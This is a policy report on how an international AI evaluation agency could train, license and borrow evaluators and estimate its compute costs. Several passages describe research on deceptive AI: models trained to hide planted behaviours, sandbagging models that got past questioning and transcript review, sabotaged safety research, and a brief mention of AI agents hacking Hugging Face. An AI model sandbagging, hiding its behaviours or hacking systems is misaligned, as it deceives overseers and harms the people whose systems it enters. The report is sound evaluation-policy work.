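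Most of the other groups cover a single risk or method. SecureBio tests for biological risks, Transluce studies how models work internally, and Gray Swan and FAR.AI try to break safeguards. Eight organisations, including METR, formed the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. All eight are in the United States or the United Kingdom. Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside group that had tested a Chinese model before its release.

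Even some government institutes have little practice in running models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint testing exercises by an international network of ten institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from labelling data to writing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published reports do not record it running a model. A recruit from such an institute might be good at designing tests but have no experience of elicitation. These institutes would be a natural source of trainees.

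Evaluators appear to have learned mostly on the job, in developers' safety teams, university laboratories or testing groups. Those who work outside a developer get limited practice. Brundage and colleagues report that outside testers usually get a model for a few days or weeks and rarely see its internals or training data. An investigation can be just as short. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

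The agency will soon have more competition for these people. From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. California and New York have similar laws that don't require audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. According to Rewind 93.5, Illinois legislator Didech argued that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do this work. He may be right about the Illinois audits, which mainly check whether a developer follows the law and its own published safety plan, but that is little evidence that accounting firms could find out what a model can do.

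### The steps from trainee to licensed evaluator

The most detailed plan for a profession of AI evaluators comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit launched in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that will also run pilot audits. It does not aim to become a large auditing firm.

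AI evaluation has only fragments of what older professions have built up.

| Step | An established profession | AI evaluators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Defined skills | Financial auditors work to detailed common standards | Early standards, with no agreed detailed criteria |
| Courses | US accountants traditionally study for five years at university | Research fellowships, and short courses on managing AI |
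| Supervised practice | US drug inspectors need two to three years before they inspect plants abroad | Informal, within each group |
| Examination | US accountants sit four papers lasting 16 hours in total | None for testing frontier models |
| Licence | US airline pilots normally need 1,500 flying hours | None |
| Continuing tests | European airline pilots normally take a simulator check every six months | None |
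| Discipline | A US oversight board can fine or bar the auditors of listed companies | Loss of reputation or of future work |

Brundage and colleagues propose a basic certificate in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Evaluators could then add specialities such as capability testing, cybersecurity or biosecurity. People without the certificate could still do limited technical work, so a biologist could help write a test. Brundage and colleagues also propose extra training for university researchers, who already have many of the technical skills and might welcome the income. Training them is probably the quickest way to enlarge the field, although many will later want jobs at AI developers.

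Supervised practice is the hardest step to speed up. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration had about 190 investigators for most of its foreign drug inspections, and 58 vacancies. Hiring could not quickly end the shortage, because new staff needed years of experience before they could inspect abroad. An AI agency that hired many beginners at once would face the same delay, with fewer experienced people to supervise them.

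Companies already sell certificates for AI auditors. Certiprof offers one to people who pass a 60-minute test of 40 multiple-choice questions, and TRECCERT has an accredited version. Both are based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. These certificates might help someone who reviews a developer's procedures, but a multiple-choice test cannot show whether a candidate can draw out a model's hidden abilities.

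To discipline auditors, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The United States created that board after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from advising it. An AI version would set standards, repeat some audits to check them, and fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. It could pay its staff more than a government does, and several governments could appoint its board.

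An international agency could take on this role, especially if it left most testing to national institutes. It would then need a way to have its own evaluations checked, because it could hardly discipline outside auditors for mistakes that nobody looked for in its own work.

Even well-qualified people can fail if their employer pressures them. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, the US aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify much of the design on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39 per cent of these employees reported undue pressure from managers and 29 per cent feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Licensing individual AI evaluators would therefore do little good if developers employed them.

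### Giving trainees models with planted flaws

To measure an evaluator's skill, a trainer can train a flaw into an open-weight model and check that the flaw appears. Trainees receive this model along with others that have no flaw. The models serve the same purpose as the sealed containers at Los Alamos. Trainees say which models are flawed, what is wrong with each and how sure they are, and the trainer compares their answers with the truth.

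*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a published collection of 56 models that trainers could use for practice. It has four models for each of 14 planted behaviours, which include flattering users, opposing AI regulation and secretly favouring one country. None of the models reveals its behaviour when asked directly.

The researchers tested the collection with an AI investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 that could question each model and then make ten guesses about its behaviour. When the investigator could only chat with the models, one of its guesses was right in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised the rate to 58 per cent. Tools for examining the models' internals helped somewhat on the easier models but not on the harder ones.

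A small AI model's mistakes suggest what a course should teach, although its scores do not predict a person's. The investigator sometimes underused a tool, mistook noise for evidence, or failed to work out what good evidence meant. Trainees could practise avoiding each mistake separately. They could not sit their final examination on the same 56 models, because anyone can look up the answers.

### How people have scored in blind exercises

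Experienced testers have found planted flaws very hard to detect. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a team of three or four people from AISI and its partners had to decide which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on tests than they could. Two of the five were sandbagging.

In the first phase the testers had 160 person-hours. They could question the models, read records of earlier tests and examine the models' internals, but could not train them further. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagging model and wrongly labelling all three honest ones as sandbagging. In the second phase they had another 80 hours and could also train the models on a few worked examples of the test questions. They then classified two correctly. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average.

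The extra training was more useful than this score suggests. A single worked example was enough to bring both sandbagging models back to full performance. Some honest models improved as well, so the training did not settle which models had been sandbagging. But an agency mostly needs to know what a model can do, so it may not matter why the score was low at first. The exercise involved one team and a few models that the opposing team had trained to deceive it, so it can't give a general success rate.

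A larger exercise tested skills closer to those of a safety-case reviewer. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 auditors examined the complete records of research projects, some of which a researcher had sabotaged. They had 90 minutes of active work for each audit and knew that about half the projects were honest. They could use AI assistants and rerun experiments with as much compute as they wanted.

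They fully identified the planted flaw in only 17 per cent of 104 audits. Shown one sabotaged and one honest project, they would have rated the sabotaged one more suspicious about 59 per cent of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. The best AI auditors probably did better, although they could not run experiments. Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32 per cent of the flaws.

People did much better when the researchers counted only the best of several audits of the same project. With half marks for a partly correct diagnosis, a single audit scored 21.9 per cent on average, the better of two scored 33.9 per cent, and the best of all the audits of a project scored 47 per cent. The gain depends on somebody being able to tell the correct diagnosis from the wrong ones. Still, the results suggest that the agency should give two reviewers the same safety case and keep them apart until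 both have written down their conclusions.

These results make a fair pass mark hard to set. Nearly all of today's specialists might fail if the agency required candidates to find most of the flaws, but if it set the mark at their current level, it would be licensing people who miss most of them. The agency could start by comparing what each candidate finds using AI tools with what the same tools find alone, and it should fail anyone who adds nothing.

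The examination also needs enough models to separate skill from luck. Suppose half the models are flawed and candidates only have to say which.

| Examination | Someone who guesses passes | Someone right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 models, 4 correct to pass | 19% | 74% |
| 20 models, 14 correct to pass | 6% | 91% |

The AISI exercise allowed 32 person-hours per model in its first phase. At that rate, 20 models would take one candidate 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. The agency could spread the models over a two-year course and count each one towards the final mark. Asking candidates to name the flaw would make guessing much harder, so fewer models might be enough.

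Trainees should also practise on sets made up mostly of honest models. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if one research project in a hundred were sabotaged, less than 2 per cent of the projects their auditors flagged would be real cases. An evaluator trained only on sets split evenly between honest and dishonest models could send the agency too many false alarms.

### How many evaluators a course would produce

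Suppose the agency runs a two-year course, admits 40 people at the start of each year, and loses 20 per cent of trainees and qualified evaluators every year. Of the first 40, about 26 finish the course. By the end of the fifth year, four groups have qualified, and the number still working is

40 × (0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵) ≈ 76.

By then 200 people have started the course, and 32 of them are halfway through it. If nothing changed, the number of qualified evaluators would level off at 128, because at that point new graduates would only replace the evaluators who left.

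| Change to the plan | Qualified evaluators after five years |
|---|---|
| None | 76 |
| Yearly loss of 11%, as at the IAEA | 107 |
| One-year course | 108 |
| 60 entrants a year | 113 |
| Nobody leaves during the course | 118 |

Keeping trainees until they qualify would help most, and the agency might do it fairly cheaply by paying part of their salary as a bonus at the end of the course. Shortening the course to one year, if that were long enough to train them, would help about as much as recruiting 17 more people a year.

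The 76 qualified people would outnumber the agency's 55 testing and reviewing posts, but only 13 of them would have three years' experience since qualifying, so the course could not supply the 20 leading experts. The course would also need supervisors from the same field of a few hundred people as those experts. There would be 72 trainees at the start of each year, so if each supervisor took four, the agency would need 18 supervisors.

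The course would also come too late to meet the initial demand. If it began in January 2027, nobody would qualify until the end of 2028, almost a year after the Illinois audits start. For its first few years, the agency would have to depend on people who had learned the work elsewhere.

### Licensing now or waiting

Early licensing would help governments and developers tell good evaluators from bad ones. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety, but it specifies no test of that expertise. The bill also requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards, but Brundage and colleagues say no sufficiently detailed criteria for frontier AI are generally accepted.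 Until some are, developers can choose the auditors they find most convenient. Brundage has suggested that developers should pay for audits without choosing who carries them out, which would work better with a list of qualified auditors to assign.

A licence could tie evaluators to methods that soon stop working. In AISI's exercise, sandbagging models got past both questioning and a reading of their answers, methods that might once have seemed a sensible core for an examination. Training the models on worked examples restored their performance, but models that reason about how to hide their abilities might resist it. The skills that evaluators need could also change. A syllabus from 2025 would probably not have covered examining models during training. MINT Research reports that Apollo Research now wants outsiders to do this, in case bad behaviour appears partway through and is hidden by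 the end.

A licence would be hard to change once people's jobs depended on it. Evaluators who had spent two years learning a method would have a reason to defend it, as would firms that wanted to use their licensed staff to keep newcomers out. Financial auditing has had a milder version of this problem. Its oversight board has repeatedly criticised auditors for working through checklists while missing wider faults, even though they were fully licensed.

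Most of this danger comes from licensing particular methods. Rules that bar evaluators from testing companies whose shares they own, or that require them to keep full records and sign their findings, should remain useful however models change. The agency could therefore make these rules permanent and test technical skill separately, judging candidates by their results. Candidates could use any method on models they had not seen before, and examiners would replace the models every year. A pass could expire after 12 or 18 months, so that nobody could rely for long on an old technique.

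The agency could examine its own staff this way without a new law. It could offer the exam to national institutes and private firms after a few rounds, if high scorers also found more problems in real models.

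## Borrowing experts from governments, institutes and companies

An international AI agency could not train its own evaluators in time for its first few years, so it would have to borrow some from governments, national institutes and companies. The IAEA borrows a few dozen specialists for particular jobs. At CERN, visitors paid by other institutions do most of the research.

### The IAEA's support programmes

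Since 1977, governments have helped the IAEA's inspectors through voluntary schemes called member state support programmes. By January 2024, 23 countries and the European Commission had each set one up, according to GAO. The programmes give money and equipment, analyse samples and lend experts. Germany's programme, for example, trains inspectors to work at uranium enrichment plants.

Every two years the IAEA publishes a list of what it needs. It then sends requests, called tasks, to governments it thinks can help, sometimes naming the laboratory it would prefer. In 2022 it was tracking 410 tasks with 22 programmes. The United States had taken 105 of them, more than the European Commission, France and the United Kingdom combined. Russia had taken 12 and China three. If an AI agency borrowed experts in the same pattern, its largest contributor would be the United States, whose companies it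 would also test most often.

The programmes exist partly because member states saw the IAEA as an inspection body and did not want it to do research. The IAEA therefore accepted that its members should develop the better equipment and methods it needed.

This can be very slow. In 2007 the IAEA proposed a system that would check cylinders of uranium without an inspector present. Two American laboratories worked out how to analyse the measurements, and in 2013 the IAEA formally asked for a prototype, which arrived in February 2022. An AI agency could not wait that long for a test of models that change every few months. Research would also be harder to separate from routine work, because testers have to keep inventing better tools to draw out what each new model can do.

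Governments make no annual commitment to their support programmes for the IAEA, according to the agency's *Member States Support Programmes*. Because this support could stop, the IAEA pays for inspections and inspectors' salaries entirely from its regular budget.

### Cost-free experts and the search for an AI engineer

In 2022, voluntary contributions paid for 35 cost-free experts and 24 junior professional officers in the IAEA's safeguards department. A cost-free expert is a specialist with skills the IAEA lacks or cannot afford. A member state covers all or part of the expert's cost for one to seven years. Junior officers usually stay for two years. The 59 people were equal to about 7 per cent of the department's staff. At an AI agency with 250 staff, the same proportion would be 17 people.

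Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Cost-Free Experts* describes the American programme's three arrangements to applicants. Most experts get an IAEA contract, generally for two years, and the United States reimburses the IAEA for the whole cost. Less often, a government or institution pays the expert directly or shares the cost with the IAEA. An AI agency should prefer the first arrangement, because an expert who works under the agency's rules has a clearer duty to it than one on a government's payroll.

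Even so, the sponsor keeps some control. Brookhaven screens American applicants and forwards only those it approves to the IAEA. The State Department also limits the junior posts it funds to US citizens. One such post offered about $74,000 tax-free, plus relocation to Vienna, to someone with two years' experience, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Associate NDA Systems Engineer JPO at the IAEA* (2023).

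The IAEA has used this route to look for an AI engineer. Its *Job Description* asks for someone to adapt open-weight models to the department's work and run them on its own secure computers. The P-3 post requires five years' experience with AI systems. Brookhaven still listed the 2025 request at the fifth of six stages in autumn 2026, with the IAEA preparing an offer. American money had removed the budget problem, but the IAEA was still recruiting on the UN pay scale through a process with many steps.

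Consultants can probably start sooner than staff. The IAEA's *External Posted Requisitions* (2025) lists a nine-month consultancy advertised for two weeks in August 2025 and a three-year staff post advertised for three weeks.

Borrowed staff often stay longer than planned. Of the 20 returning Americans who answered Gallucci and Poe's online questionnaire, 12 had been cost-free experts or junior officers and eight had held ordinary staff posts. Fifteen of the 20 had extended their first contract, many more than once. If an agency relaxed its rules for short-term visitors, some of them could therefore still be there five years later.

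### CERN's visiting scientists

CERN has about 2,700 staff members and around 12,000 visiting scientists, whom it calls users. CERN's *Personnel Statistics 2019* (2020) divides its people into staff members, fellows and associated members, and includes users in the last group.

| Group | Who pays them | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Staff members | CERN | Usually up to five years at first, with a chance to compete for an indefinite contract |
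| Fellows | CERN | Early-career posts of up to about three years |
| Users | Their universities or laboratories | Registration with CERN, but no CERN salary |

CERN's staff run the accelerators and the site, while its users design the experiments, build much of the equipment and analyse the results. CERN has more than four users for each staff member, but this ratio exaggerates the users' share of the work because most of them spend only part of the year there.

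At CERN's ratio of visitors to staff, an AI agency with 250 staff would have about 1,100 visitors, several times the few hundred full-time testers at non-profits and government institutes.

CERN attracts so many visiting researchers because no university could build its accelerators. The researchers' home institutions also contribute computers to a shared grid, which ran about 1.5 million jobs a day in 2025, according to CERN's *Annual Progress Report 2025*. An AI agency would need to offer something just as scarce, and the most likely candidate is early access to frontier models. Without it, outside experts would have little reason to come.

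CERN also has less to keep secret. Its founding convention requires it to publish its results, so visiting physicists take home little that will not soon be public. A visiting expert at an AI agency might take home a developer's trade secrets or dangerous biological knowledge.

The agency could still copy CERN's large experiments, in which each participating institute signs an agreement on what it will contribute and then finds the people itself. An AI agency might ask a national institute to provide two biologists at all times for five years. If one left, the institute, rather than the agency, would have to find a replacement.

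### Who ran the models in the joint tests

The international network of AI institutes has already pooled experts to test models. In their November 2026 study, Adan and colleagues recorded each institute's role in the network's three joint exercises in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The study has 29 records because the network had ten institutes and the United States missed the last exercise.

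| Institute | Exercises with a known role | Led all or part | Led or designed new parts | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

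In eight of these records, an institute led all or part of an exercise and also ran models. Of the other 14 records with a known role, only five include running models. The role is blank in the remaining seven because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders.

In the third exercise, Singapore ran Kenya's ten fraud and phishing tasks on its own platform and set the scoring rules. Kenya has no documented model runs of its own, and neither does Canada, which translated prompts and analysed the answers in Cantonese and Farsi. Canada is a wealthy country, so a lack of money can't fully explain why some countries have no documented runs.

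This division of work matters because the staff who can spot scoring mistakes may be unable to correct them. In the third exercise, AI models marked many of the answers and disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on which model did the marking. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, but nothing in the published reports suggests that they could change the scoring or rerun the test. Adan and colleagues do not claim that the division of work caused the errors.

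An AI agency that supplied experts but had no compute or model access would be in much the same position as Kenya. Suppose one of its biologists writes an excellent test, which a model passes once in twenty attempts on average. If the institute running the test saves money by allowing five attempts instead of fifty, the chance of seeing at least one success falls from 92 to 23 per cent. The biologist could object, but could not rerun the test without compute and access to the model.

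The agency would not have to own a data centre to control its computing power. Adan and colleagues treat evaluators as controlling their resources if no provider can take those resources away during the funded period. By that standard, a secure grant counts in full, while free credits from a company count only partly. One of the 12 African evaluation projects they studied, at Sunbird AI in Uganda, reached a high level of independence with about 20 hours of advanced chip time from a foundation grant. Sunbird was testing speech recognition, and an agency testing frontier models would need far more chip time.

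The study relies on published documents, which may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. A blank entry means that no report mentions a role, but the institute may still have had one. Canada and Kenya may have chosen to specialise in languages and task design. Adan and colleagues also count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so evaluators without infrastructure score lower partly by definition. The study is good evidence of how the network divided its work, but weaker evidence of what any institute could do.

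Its recommendations would still suit an agreement between the agency and national institutes. Each participant would lead at least one area of testing, including the scoring, and have its own access to the models and compute. The terms would be in writing and last several years. Participants could publish separately and keep using the tests they helped to build.

### Government secondees, contractors and former developer staff

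Governments and national institutes could lend the agency staff for a time, as secondees. The agency could also hire contractors or bring in people who have left AI developers.

| | Government secondee | Contractor | Former developer employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast under a standing agreement, but possibly over a year without one | Weeks, if the contract is already in place | Months, as for other recruits |
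| Cost to the agency | Little or nothing | High for each week of work | A full salary, probably with an allowance |
| Secrecy | Home government may expect reports | May work for several developers at once | Knows a former employer's secrets and may have promised not to reveal them |
| Conflict of interest | Loyalty to a government and its companies | Wants future contracts from developers | May own shares or hope to return |

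Contractors make most sense for short jobs. A contractor who wanted the equivalent of $600,000 a year would charge about $14,300 a week over 42 working weeks, before any fee for the contractor's firm. Testing one model in one risk area takes about eight person-weeks, which would cost $114,000 at that rate. After 11 weeks, the contractor would have cost as much as a P-5 staff member in Vienna takes home in a year. The break-even point would come somewhat later once the staff member's pension, office and support costs are included.

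Secondees may cost the agency little, but their home institutes lose their work, and that loss would matter most in the busiest weeks. The agency might then need 33 evaluators on top of its regular 29. National institutes could not easily lend that many, because they would be testing the same models themselves. Joint teams would help more, since one set of tests could serve both the institute and the agency.

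Governments also worry about what their own people might reveal. Brookhaven tells American applicants not to mention security clearances anywhere in their documents. A government may forbid a secondee who knows how a biological weapon works to tell colleagues from other countries why a test is too easy. The agency may then have to accept a finished test from that government and check it as well as it can.

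Former employees of AI developers have the scarcest knowledge, especially of how companies train their models. Some also own large amounts of stock in these companies. If a critical report lowered a company's share price by 1 per cent, an evaluator with $10 million of its shares would lose $100,000, almost eight months of a P-5 official's pay.

### Rules on conflicts of interest

The agency could apply the same three kinds of rule to all borrowed experts, varying the details by group. Recusal means staying out of cases in which one has a personal interest.

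| | Government secondee | Contractor | Former developer employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Who pays the salary, and any duty to report home | All developers that paid the firm in the past two years | Shares, pension rights, loans and job offers |
| Recusal | No final judgement on models from the sponsor's country | No work on a developer that paid the firm in the past year | No work on the former employer's models for a year, or ever on a model they helped to build |
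| Waiting period afterwards | Six months before working for a developer they tested | As long as the assignment, up to six months | Six months before working for a developer they tested |

The one-year recusal has a precedent in the US federal government, where officials normally stay out of cases involving an employer they left within the past year. An AI agency would need more than a time limit, because a model released 14 months after someone resigned might still contain their work.

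These rules could leave the agency without a qualified person to lead a test. Suppose it has two senior people in each of five risk areas, and all ten came from three developers in equal proportions and at random. The chance that both people in a given area came from the same developer is one in three. The chance of this happening in at least one of the five areas is

1 − (2/3)⁵ ≈ 87 per cent.

If both senior experts in an area came from the same company, neither could test that company's next model. The agency should therefore check candidates' former employers before it fills the second senior post in each area. When it needs a recused expert's knowledge, it can let them answer the team's written questions without taking part in the decision.

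Banning secondees entirely from testing their own country's models would waste too much expertise, since most of the people who know American models best are in the United States. American secondees could build the tests and help run them, as long as someone from another country checked the records and signed the findings.

Waiting periods are hard to enforce on people who have already left. The agency could pay them during the wait, which would cost about $78,000 for a P-5 employee over six months, and stop paying anyone who broke the rule. It should not impose a six-month wait on a contractor who worked for three weeks, because few would accept the job on those terms.

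Disclosure lets outsiders judge the remaining conflicts of interest. One of the African projects in Adan and colleagues' study, a set of language tests called Uhura, used free credits from OpenAI to evaluate OpenAI's models, and several of the project's co-authors worked at the company. Readers need to know this, even though it does not make the results wrong. The agency could publish the employers and funders of everyone who worked on a report, but leave out the names of people who handle weapons information.

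The agency would also receive offers of help from companies it tests. The IAEA is exploring a fund that would accept money, services and equipment from private companies, and already has an agreement with the training academy of Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear company. A developer's current employees could explain how its systems work or repair faulty test software, but they should not choose tests, score results or see the agency's plans for later tests.

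### Work that permanent staff should keep

The IAEA's practice is a sensible place to start. It borrows people to develop tools, analyse data and train others, but uses its own staff for inspections. An AI agency would have to keep more than inspections, because the result of an evaluation depends on many small decisions about how to run it. Its permanent staff should:

- choose which models and risks to test, and decide in advance what result would count as dangerous;
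- hold the secret test questions, the developers' confidential material and the passwords to both;
- run the decisive tests, or repeat them when an outside team has run them first;
- lead site inspections and incident investigations;
- write and sign the conclusions, including any decision that a developer has broken its commitments.

Borrowed experts could do much of the remaining work. They could write new tests, build elicitation tools, translate prompts, teach recruits and carry out the blind repeats of one evaluation in ten. They could also argue against draft conclusions before the agency publishes them, which suits people who will not have to defend the report later.

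The agency should also give each borrowed specialist a permanent colleague who learns the work alongside them. The IAEA normally gets a final report from a cost-free expert, but a report is a poor way to teach elicitation. If no permanent employee can run the expert's test by a month before the contract ends, the agency should extend the contract or stop relying on the test.

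## Estimating how much compute the agency needs

The agency's testers, permanent or borrowed, would need compute for almost everything they do. They would use it mainly to send requests to a developer's model, to run open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) on the agency's own chips, and to study or retrain models. The agency would not train frontier models from scratch, but the compute needed to do so is a useful comparison for these other uses.

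| Use | Typical unit | Chips | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying a developer's model | One long attempt at a task | The developer's | $75 |
| Hosting an open-weight model | One copy with a trillion parameters, for a year | 8 | $350,000 |
| Research and further training | 200 short training runs on that model | At least 84 at a time | $104,000 |
| Training a frontier model | One final training run | 145,000 for 100 days | $870 million |

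### What each use costs

Developers charge for queries by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* prices that model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* prices its model at $10 and $50.

The cost of a test depends mostly on how long the model works. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports 21,730 attempts at coding, web, science and customer-service tasks for about $40,000, or less than $2 each. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested models on AI research tasks, the average task cost $89.90 with Claude Opus 4.7, $16.50 with GPT-5.5 and about $4 with the cheapest models. In MirrorCode, a test run by the research institute Epoch AI, a model rebuilds an existing program without seeing its code. One attempt at one of the largest programs took 19 days and cost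 $2,600, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

Some tests also need chips for the model to use while it works on the tasks. METR's RE-Bench gives a model seven machine-learning problems and up to eight hours on one to six H100 chips for each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) estimates that one pass through all seven problems takes 56 to 336 chip-hours, which costs $140 to $840 at $2.50 per chip-hour.

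Retraining a large model takes surprisingly little arithmetic. Training requires about six operations per token for each active parameter, and most large models activate only a fraction of their parameters for any one token. If a trillion-parameter model activates 50 billion, further training on a billion tokens takes

6 × 50 billion × 1 billion = 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so one run would take 208 hours and cost about $520. Doing 200 runs with different data or settings would cost $104,000.

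Memory is the bigger obstacle. The standard training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each parameter. A model with one trillion parameters therefore needs about 16,000 gigabytes (GB), or at least 84 chips with 192 GB each. Other methods train only a small set of added parameters and need little more memory than running the model does. Studying a model's internals usually takes about as much compute as running it, but researchers need to control the chips and repeat their experiments many times.

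Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the same speed and price, that would take nearly 350 million H100-hours and would cost $870 million. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch AI's own cost estimates, in which the most expensive run cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The final training run is also only part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and that a tenth of it went to final training runs for models it released.

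### The price of one evaluation

The cost of testing a model as an agent is

tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token.

The price is the hardest part to estimate, because an AI agent rereads its whole conversation before each step, which makes nearly all the tokens input. In *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of web-search agents, models read 2,783 million tokens and wrote 60.5 million, about 2 per cent of the total.

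Developers also give a large discount when a model rereads text that their servers have stored, which they call a cache read. For Fable 5.2 this costs $0.20 per million tokens. New text costs more if the server stores it for later. Anthropic charges a quarter extra for this on a similar model, which would make the price $10 for Fable 5.2. If 95 per cent of the input comes from the cache, a million tokens cost roughly

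0.93 × $0.20 + 0.05 × $10 + 0.02 × $40 ≈ $1.50.

This is close to what AISI found in practice. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that 100 million tokens cost about $85, or 85 cents per million, with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, which are cheaper than Fable 5.2. Without the cache, the price would be about $8.60 per million. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* discusses an estimate of $12,500 for a 100-million-token attempt by Claude Mythos Preview. Crosley treats this as an upper limit because it applies the output price to every token.

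Suppose the agency sets a model 200 tasks, allows 20 attempts at each and lets every attempt use 50 million tokens. The cost is

200 × 20 × 50 million × $1.50 per million = $300,000.

With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the same test would cost $15,000. Both estimates assume that every attempt uses all its tokens, but many would finish early. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. The agency's bill could therefore be well below $300,000.

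Marking the answers can cost a lot too. *LongSearchEval* used AI models to write the marking schemes, check sources and judge the answers, which added 62 per cent to the cost of collecting the answers. Marking is nearly free when a program can check the result, for instance by confirming that the model has found a hidden password. Anthropic halves its prices for requests that can wait, but this discount suits marking better than agents, which need each reply before taking the next step.

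### Hosting a trillion-parameter model

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has a trillion parameters. At one byte each, they fill about 1,000 GB. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the memory of Google's TPUv7 chip as 192 GB, so six chips would be enough for the parameters. The agency would probably use eight, with 1,536 GB in total, because the chips also need room for working data.

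Most of that working data is results the model stores for every token in a conversation to avoid recalculating them. A model with 60 layers that stores 2,048 one-byte numbers per layer would need about 123 kilobytes per token. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the earlier part of a conversation with a summary once the conversation passed 130,000 tokens. At that length, the stored results would take up 16 GB per run. In the next table, a tenth of the memory is kept free for other software.

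| Hardware | Total memory | Left for working data | Runs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 chips with 192 GB each | 1,536 GB | 380 GB | 24 |
| Nvidia GB200 rack, 72 chips | 14,000 GB | 11,600 GB | 730 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack, 72 chips | 20,000 GB | 17,000 GB | 1,060 |

A GB200 rack has nine times as many chips as the smallest set but enough memory for 30 times as many runs, because all the runs share one copy of the parameters. But each run would slow down long before the memory was full. Some models compress their working data and would need much less memory.

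In an attempt that uses 50 million tokens, the model writes about one million of them, which takes 5.6 hours at 50 tokens a second. Eight chips handling 24 runs at a time would need 39 days for all 4,000 attempts in the evaluation above. Three sets of eight would finish in 13 days. Newer chips do at least twice as much work as an H100, so $5 an hour per chip is a reasonable guess at their price. At that price, the evaluation would cost about $37,000.

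Hosting an open-weight model may not save money. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The whole evaluation would then cost $92,000 with GLM-5.2 or $2,400 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The agency would host models mainly so that it could keep its tests secret and examine or retrain the models.

### Why better models cost more to test

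AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared how long 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks take a skilled human with the fewest tokens any AI agent needed to solve them. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. Doubling the length of a task multiplies the tokens needed by 1.6 to 2.

AISI also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks frontier models can complete has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If both trends continue, the number of tokens needed for the hardest tasks models can complete will grow by a factor of 3.5 to 6 each year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast. Repeating last year's test therefore gets cheaper, but the agency would also have to pay for longer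 tasks.

A tester who doesn't pay for enough tokens can badly underestimate a model's abilities. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models in AISI's study had an 80 per cent chance of completing cyber tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take a person about 14 hours. AISI still uses the lower limit to compare models over time, but acknowledges that it understates what they can do.

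Repeated attempts also add to the compute needed. AISI's simulated attack on a company network, called The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview succeeded in three out of ten attempts when AISI gave it 100 million tokens per attempt.

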